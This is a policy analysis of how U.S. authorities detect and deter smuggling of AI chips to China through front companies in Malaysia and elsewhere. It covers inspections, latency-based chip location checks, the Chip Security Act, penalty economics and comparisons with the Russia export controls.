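Sceptics can still fairly object that confirmed amounts are small. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, falsely declared as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is less than 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian trade data. Seizures would be small if there were little smuggling, but also if customs officers missed most of it.

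Nvidia's argument is strongest for the biggest training clusters. A developer that buys smuggled chips in batches of a few hundred gets a mix of chip models and no help from the manufacturer in connecting them. No known case shows anyone assembling tens of thousands of smuggled chips into one system. Smuggled chips could therefore make up a third of China's computing power but provide less than a third of the computing used to train its largest models.

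## Inspections, location checks and penalties

Once a front company has the chips, BIS can send an officer to look for them, use signals from the chips to check their location, or punish the people who moved them. The front company weakens each method in a different way. An officer can count servers without knowing who really owns them, and a fine achieves little if the company that owes it has no money.

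### Staff and money at BIS

BIS is small for an agency that polices exports to the whole world. It had 585 funded positions in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, and it asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027 (Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). About half of the 2026 money went to enforcement, as Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee:

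| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials posted abroad | 25 | 65 |

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a bill on 12 November that would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the bill's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is most of what BIS asked for, but the bill is only a committee's proposal.

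The posted officers matter most for front companies in Malaysia or Singapore, because they make most of the visits. There were only 12 officers in June 2025 (Axios, 2025).

### End-use checks and their results

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted abroad made about 88% of them, or roughly 135 each if there were 12 officers all year. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, and BIS does not publish how many concerned AI chips.

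BIS made only 54 of the checks before deciding on a licence, in a year when it processed about 30,500 applications. It made the other 1,786 after the goods had shipped. A visit before shipment is much more useful against a company like Tamarind, because it is easier to act on the discovery that a data centre doesn't exist while the servers are still in California. Most buyers in Malaysia and four other countries now need a licence for advanced chips, so if BIS has enough officers, it can make many more of these visits.

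BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks in fiscal 2024, about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Checking AI chips is more feasible than that share suggests, because most of those exports were probably of little interest to an inspector and one visit to a data centre can cover thousands of servers. Over four months in early 2025, Malaysia's imports of AI chips and similar processors were worth as much as about 26,000 servers at $250,000 each. Twenty-five officers could not track that many machines one by one, but they could visit the data centres big enough to run them.

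BIS's annual report doesn't give the results of the 2025 checks. The best recent figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023:

| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The user has the goods and is following the rules | 544 | 80% |
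| Unfavourable | The officer found signs of a violation | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | 94 | 14% |

The last row is the most relevant to shell companies, because one reason for an unverified rating is that the officer can't find the business. In one case, a company that was supposed to receive goods in Hong Kong did not answer BIS and had no premises there. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, a public warning to exporters, but nobody at BIS nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

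After the 94 unverified checks, BIS left 15 of the parties off its internal watch list and took 706 days to add another. Staff searched spreadsheets by hand to choose which shipments to inspect, and most of those interviewed did not know or use the official guidelines for choosing them. In the China audit, 23 of 642 approved checks had never happened, and managers learned this only from the auditors. BIS accepted both recommendations in that audit and four of the six in the other audit.

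Hiring more officers would not be enough to fix this, because correctly reporting that a company does not exist achieves little if someone can place another order in its name the next week.

### What a visit can prove

An inspector can confirm that machines carrying certain serial numbers were in a building on a certain day, but can't tell on that basis alone whether the numbers belong to those machines, whether the machines will still be there next month or who is using them. The brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly used their dummy servers to exploit the first gap.

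Staging a visit becomes harder if the inspector chooses which machines to test and has them switched on. A working chip can report its own identity electronically, and the inspector can compare that with the manufacturer's records. The inspector doesn't need to test them all:

Chance of finding a dummy ≈ 1 − (share of genuine machines)^(number tested)

If a tenth of the servers at a large site are dummies, testing 30 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). If half are dummies, five tests give a 97% chance. But if only one in 100 is a dummy, 30 tests will usually miss it. These odds don't apply if the host picks the machines or keeps part of the building closed.

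Unannounced inspections would also help, but BIS has no right to enter a foreign building. Its staff notify the foreign government, the company or both before a visit, which gives a smuggler time to prepare. An inspector could partly compensate by asking for evidence that is hard to produce in a week, such as a year of electricity bills. A second visit a few days later would catch a company that had borrowed servers for the first.

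BIS can pressure those who refuse checks. In October 2022 it adopted a policy of moving companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List if it could not check them within 60 days. Two months later the head of BIS reported a "change in attitude" from China's commerce ministry about allowing checks (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)). The threat works on a chipmaker with factories and customers, but it has little effect on a disposable company like Tamarind.

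### Measuring distance with timed signals

A chip can help to prove where it is without a visit. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and stops the clock.
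4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Maximum distance = (total time − processing time) × signal speed ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows up to 100 kilometres of distance.

Suppose Tamarind says its servers are in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from a trusted server in Singapore. The reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond for the chip to produce the signature. The chip is within (6 − 1) × 200 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Hangzhou, some 3,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would need at least 36 milliseconds by fibre. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would need about 24 milliseconds.

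The test can show that a chip is near where it is supposed to be, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is somewhere else. Indirect cable routes and network congestion add delay, so a reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 45 milliseconds. That would show only that the chip is within 4,400 kilometres of Singapore, an area that includes both cities. The server should therefore repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since delays can only make a chip look farther away.

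The server can also wrongly rule out a location if it allows too much time for processing. In the example, an allowance of 3 milliseconds would reduce the limit to 300 kilometres and wrongly exclude Kuala Lumpur. Using several trusted servers in different cities would narrow the area, but the method would still work poorly near a border, where 50 kilometres of fibre adds only half a millisecond.

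A smuggler can't fool the location check by relaying signals through a computer in Malaysia, because the detour adds time. But someone who copied the chip's secret key could have a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur answer for a server in Hangzhou. The owner could also disconnect the chips from the internet. The system would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate, even though some honest customers keep their machines offline for security.

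### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia now requires foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, software that began in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. It should help with known providers, but smugglers selling servers in Shenzhen will not install it.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*), and a companion bill followed in the House. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a version (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*) that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips.

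Besides timed signals, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows periodic audits at the customer's site and periodic certificates from American-headquartered companies that they still control their chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move the evidence before the auditors came. An American front buyer that lies about its customer can also lie in its certificates about the chips it holds. But the draft requires Commerce to satisfy itself that the company has secure control of the chips, so the certificates' reliability would depend largely on how Commerce did that.

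The industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, though never in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says prototypes already work on H100s. Technology that works on some chips may not work reliably on millions, but phasing it in over a year would be a reasonable way to find out.

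A second objection is that buyers may not want American hardware that can be tracked. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and shutdown functions in the H20. Supporters reply that verification would let BIS approve more exports, because the agency would not have to choose between blocking sales and accepting smuggling. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that leaves out consumer hardware and does not require a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely.

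The act was not law in early December 2026. Its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), it was due to be included in a package of amendments to the Senate version. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

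The final wording could be weaker. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) offered to the House defence bill in June begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

Even perfect location data would not show who owns a chip or rents it. If Larkspur used 5,000 H100s in Johor through Tamarind, every chip would pass a check that it was in Malaysia. Location checks are therefore good at exposing smuggling across borders, but they cannot detect a hidden renter. They would probably push some customers from smuggling chips to renting them secretly.

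### Penalties and rewards for informants

A criminal violation of export law carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors can add charges such as smuggling and money laundering. Without a criminal trial, BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, called this maximum too low to deter violators in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, and compared the $374,000 figure with the roughly $1.2 million available under the law on arms exports. The difference matters mainly for small shipments, since BIS can already seek $20 million on a $10 million server order.

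Total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler, who credits tougher enforcement. A few large cases account for much of the increase. A settlement with the software company Cadence Design Systems made up $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum. Both are large companies that can pay and want to stay in business.

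The Bureau of Industry and Security's count of criminal convictions, 65 in fiscal 2025, is also a poor guide to chip enforcement because it includes people convicted of sending guns to Mexico and a drug dealer in a case about drones. The 65 people and companies received prison sentences totaling 2,668 months.

Punishment is also slow. In the period that the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General examined, BIS opened 290 cases about exports to Russia and Belarus and closed seven. A case generally takes four to five years, according to the auditors, and a shell company can disappear in much less time.

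Informants could speed up enforcement, as the tip about the New Jersey warehouse did. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations to BIS and protect them from retaliation (Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate passed it without opposition on 20 May 2026, but the House has not acted on the bill, which is listed as "held at the desk" (wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

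If an informant's reward comes from the penalty, its size depends on what the violator can pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs an older scheme for financial fraud, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. If BIS used that formula, an accountant who exposed a $20 million violation by a server maker could receive at least $2 million. A warehouse worker who exposed a front company with no money might get nothing, even though that worker may be the only person who saw the labels being removed. A fixed reward for seized chips would solve this problem.

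### When smuggling stops paying

A simple model shows why it matters who pays the penalty. Suppose Tamarind buys servers for $10 million and can sell them in China for $12 million, a margin of 20%. Smuggling stops paying, on average, when the chance of detection reaches:

Break-even detection rate = profit if successful ÷ (profit if successful + loss if caught)

If Tamarind has to pay a fine of twice the shipment's value, it stands to gain $2 million or lose $20 million, so the break-even rate is 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. If it has no assets to pay a fine and loses only the goods, the rate is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. If it loses the goods and pays the fine, the rate is 2 ÷ 32, or about 6%.

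| Margin | Loses only the goods | Pays only the fine | Loses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 9% | 6% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| 400% | 80% | 67% | 57% |

The last row assumes a Chinese price five times the purchase cost, which matches the highest asking prices for B300 servers in late 2026. At that margin, fines and seizures alone would not make smuggling unprofitable under any realistic inspection programme.

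The model assumes that Tamarind cares only about average profit, that the margin is what remains after freight and bribes, and that BIS catches a shipment before Tamarind is paid. It also assumes that BIS collects the maximum fine at once and that nobody goes to prison. Most of these assumptions make deterrence look easier than it is. A fine deters less if it arrives five years later or if BIS settles for half the maximum. Leaving out prison has the opposite effect, because fear of prison also deters.

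Epoch's middle assumption was that a quarter of smuggling is discovered. If all of those shipments were seized, a 20% profit margin would not be worth the risk, but for a company with no assets, a 50% margin would be. Many schemes are discovered only after the servers have reached China, so the smugglers keep their profit and their risk is lower than this calculation suggests.

The company may be risking someone else's assets. Hao Global, for example, apparently used a Hong Kong company's money to pay a deposit to Lenovo. If Larkspur pays for everything in advance, Tamarind has no money at stake, and its part is profitable on average at any detection rate below 100%.

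**Individual liability** changes this because a person can't be dissolved like a company. If the owner of an empty company considers a prison sentence as bad as losing $20 million, the break-even rate on the $10 million deal returns to 9%. But this works only if the person at risk makes the decisions. A nominee clerk in Kuala Lumpur may know almost nothing, and American police can't arrest Larkspur's founder in Hangzhou.

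**Supplier liability** puts the penalty on a company that has money. A manufacturer that earns $1 million on a $10 million sale and risks a $20 million fine breaks even when the chance of being fined is 1 in 21, or about 5%. Supplier liability also gives the manufacturer a reason to check the customer, which the customer's own liability does not. But a manufacturer facing penalties for honest mistakes may refuse small or unfamiliar buyers, including genuine ones.

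**Financier liability** works by raising the interest that lenders charge. If the authorities seize one shipment in six, a lender who loses everything on those shipments has to charge 20% on the rest to break even, which would use up Tamarind's margin. The effect depends on the lender losing its money when the goods are seized, or on prosecutors tracing and confiscating the payments. A lender in China that knows about the scheme may accept the risk in return for the chips.

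### Help from Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

American officers abroad rely on local police and customs to search a warehouse or arrest anyone. These officials usually need a breach of local law to act on, and the three governments have looked for one in different ways.

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips under its Strategic Trade Act. A company must also give 30 days' notice if it knows or suspects that an item outside the official control list will be misused. The permit rule lets Malaysian customs stop a shipment without enforcing an American regulation. But imports need no permit, so Malaysia has no complete record of arriving chips that it could use to identify missing ones. The rule also doesn't cover who rents the chips.

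**Singapore** relies on its fraud laws. These can work when a front company has lied to its supplier, but they would not help if the supplier knew the truth, because nobody would have been deceived.

**Taiwan** has its own export controls and added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted customers in June 2025. Its prosecutors can also reach people whom American prosecutors can't. The United States and Taiwan have no extradition treaty, which may matter for Steven Chang in the Super Micro case. The Keelung indictment shows that Taiwan is willing to charge employees of important companies.

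The United States has tried to make this help less voluntary. BIS says that recent trade agreements require several countries to align with American export controls and coordinate on enforcement. The agreements may give inspectors better access, but a government that wants investment in data centres still has reasons not to scrutinise the centres' tenants too closely.

### Lessons from exports to Russia

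The export controls on Russia are the closest large-scale comparison. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted electronics and other goods that Russia needed for weapons. By February 2024 they had identified 50 categories as especially important. Much of the trade moved to intermediaries. Customs records cover this trade fairly well, so economists have been able to measure the results.

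Russia's imports of battlefield goods fell sharply at first and then largely recovered. The Kyiv School of Economics reported in January 2024 that Russia had imported about $8.8 billion of the most important battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the invasion. Imports of a wider group of components were down about 29%.

The controls worked partly as a tax by raising the prices Russia paid, so those dollar figures overstate the quantities it received. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters charged Russian buyers 87% more for controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, while their prices to other countries rose 9%. If Russia's spending fell by 10% and prices rose by half, it would receive about 40% fewer goods (0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6).

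Trade routes changed within months. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, in *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, as did those countries' exports to Russia. The increase replaced only a small part of the West's lost direct trade with Russia. Mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates became more important suppliers of the battlefield goods.

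On this evidence, stricter controls in Malaysia would move some of the chip trade to other countries and raise its cost without ending it. In some ways, though, AI chips are easier to control than the parts Russia wanted. Many of those parts were cheap, common and available from thousands of distributors, while AI servers are expensive and come from a few manufacturers that record their serial numbers. A missile maker needs only a few chips per missile and can pay several times the normal price, but training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so the same mark-up hurts an AI developer much more. Russia could also buy many substitutes from China, while Chinese developers have no comparable source of chips as good as Nvidia's.

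The comparison with Russia is too optimistic in other ways. Dozens of countries restricted exports to Russia under their own laws, but the chip controls are mainly American, so a middleman in Singapore may not have broken any local law. China is also a far bigger and richer market than Russia. And unlike a missile maker, which needs the physical part, an AI developer can leave the chips in Johor and rent them under another company's name.
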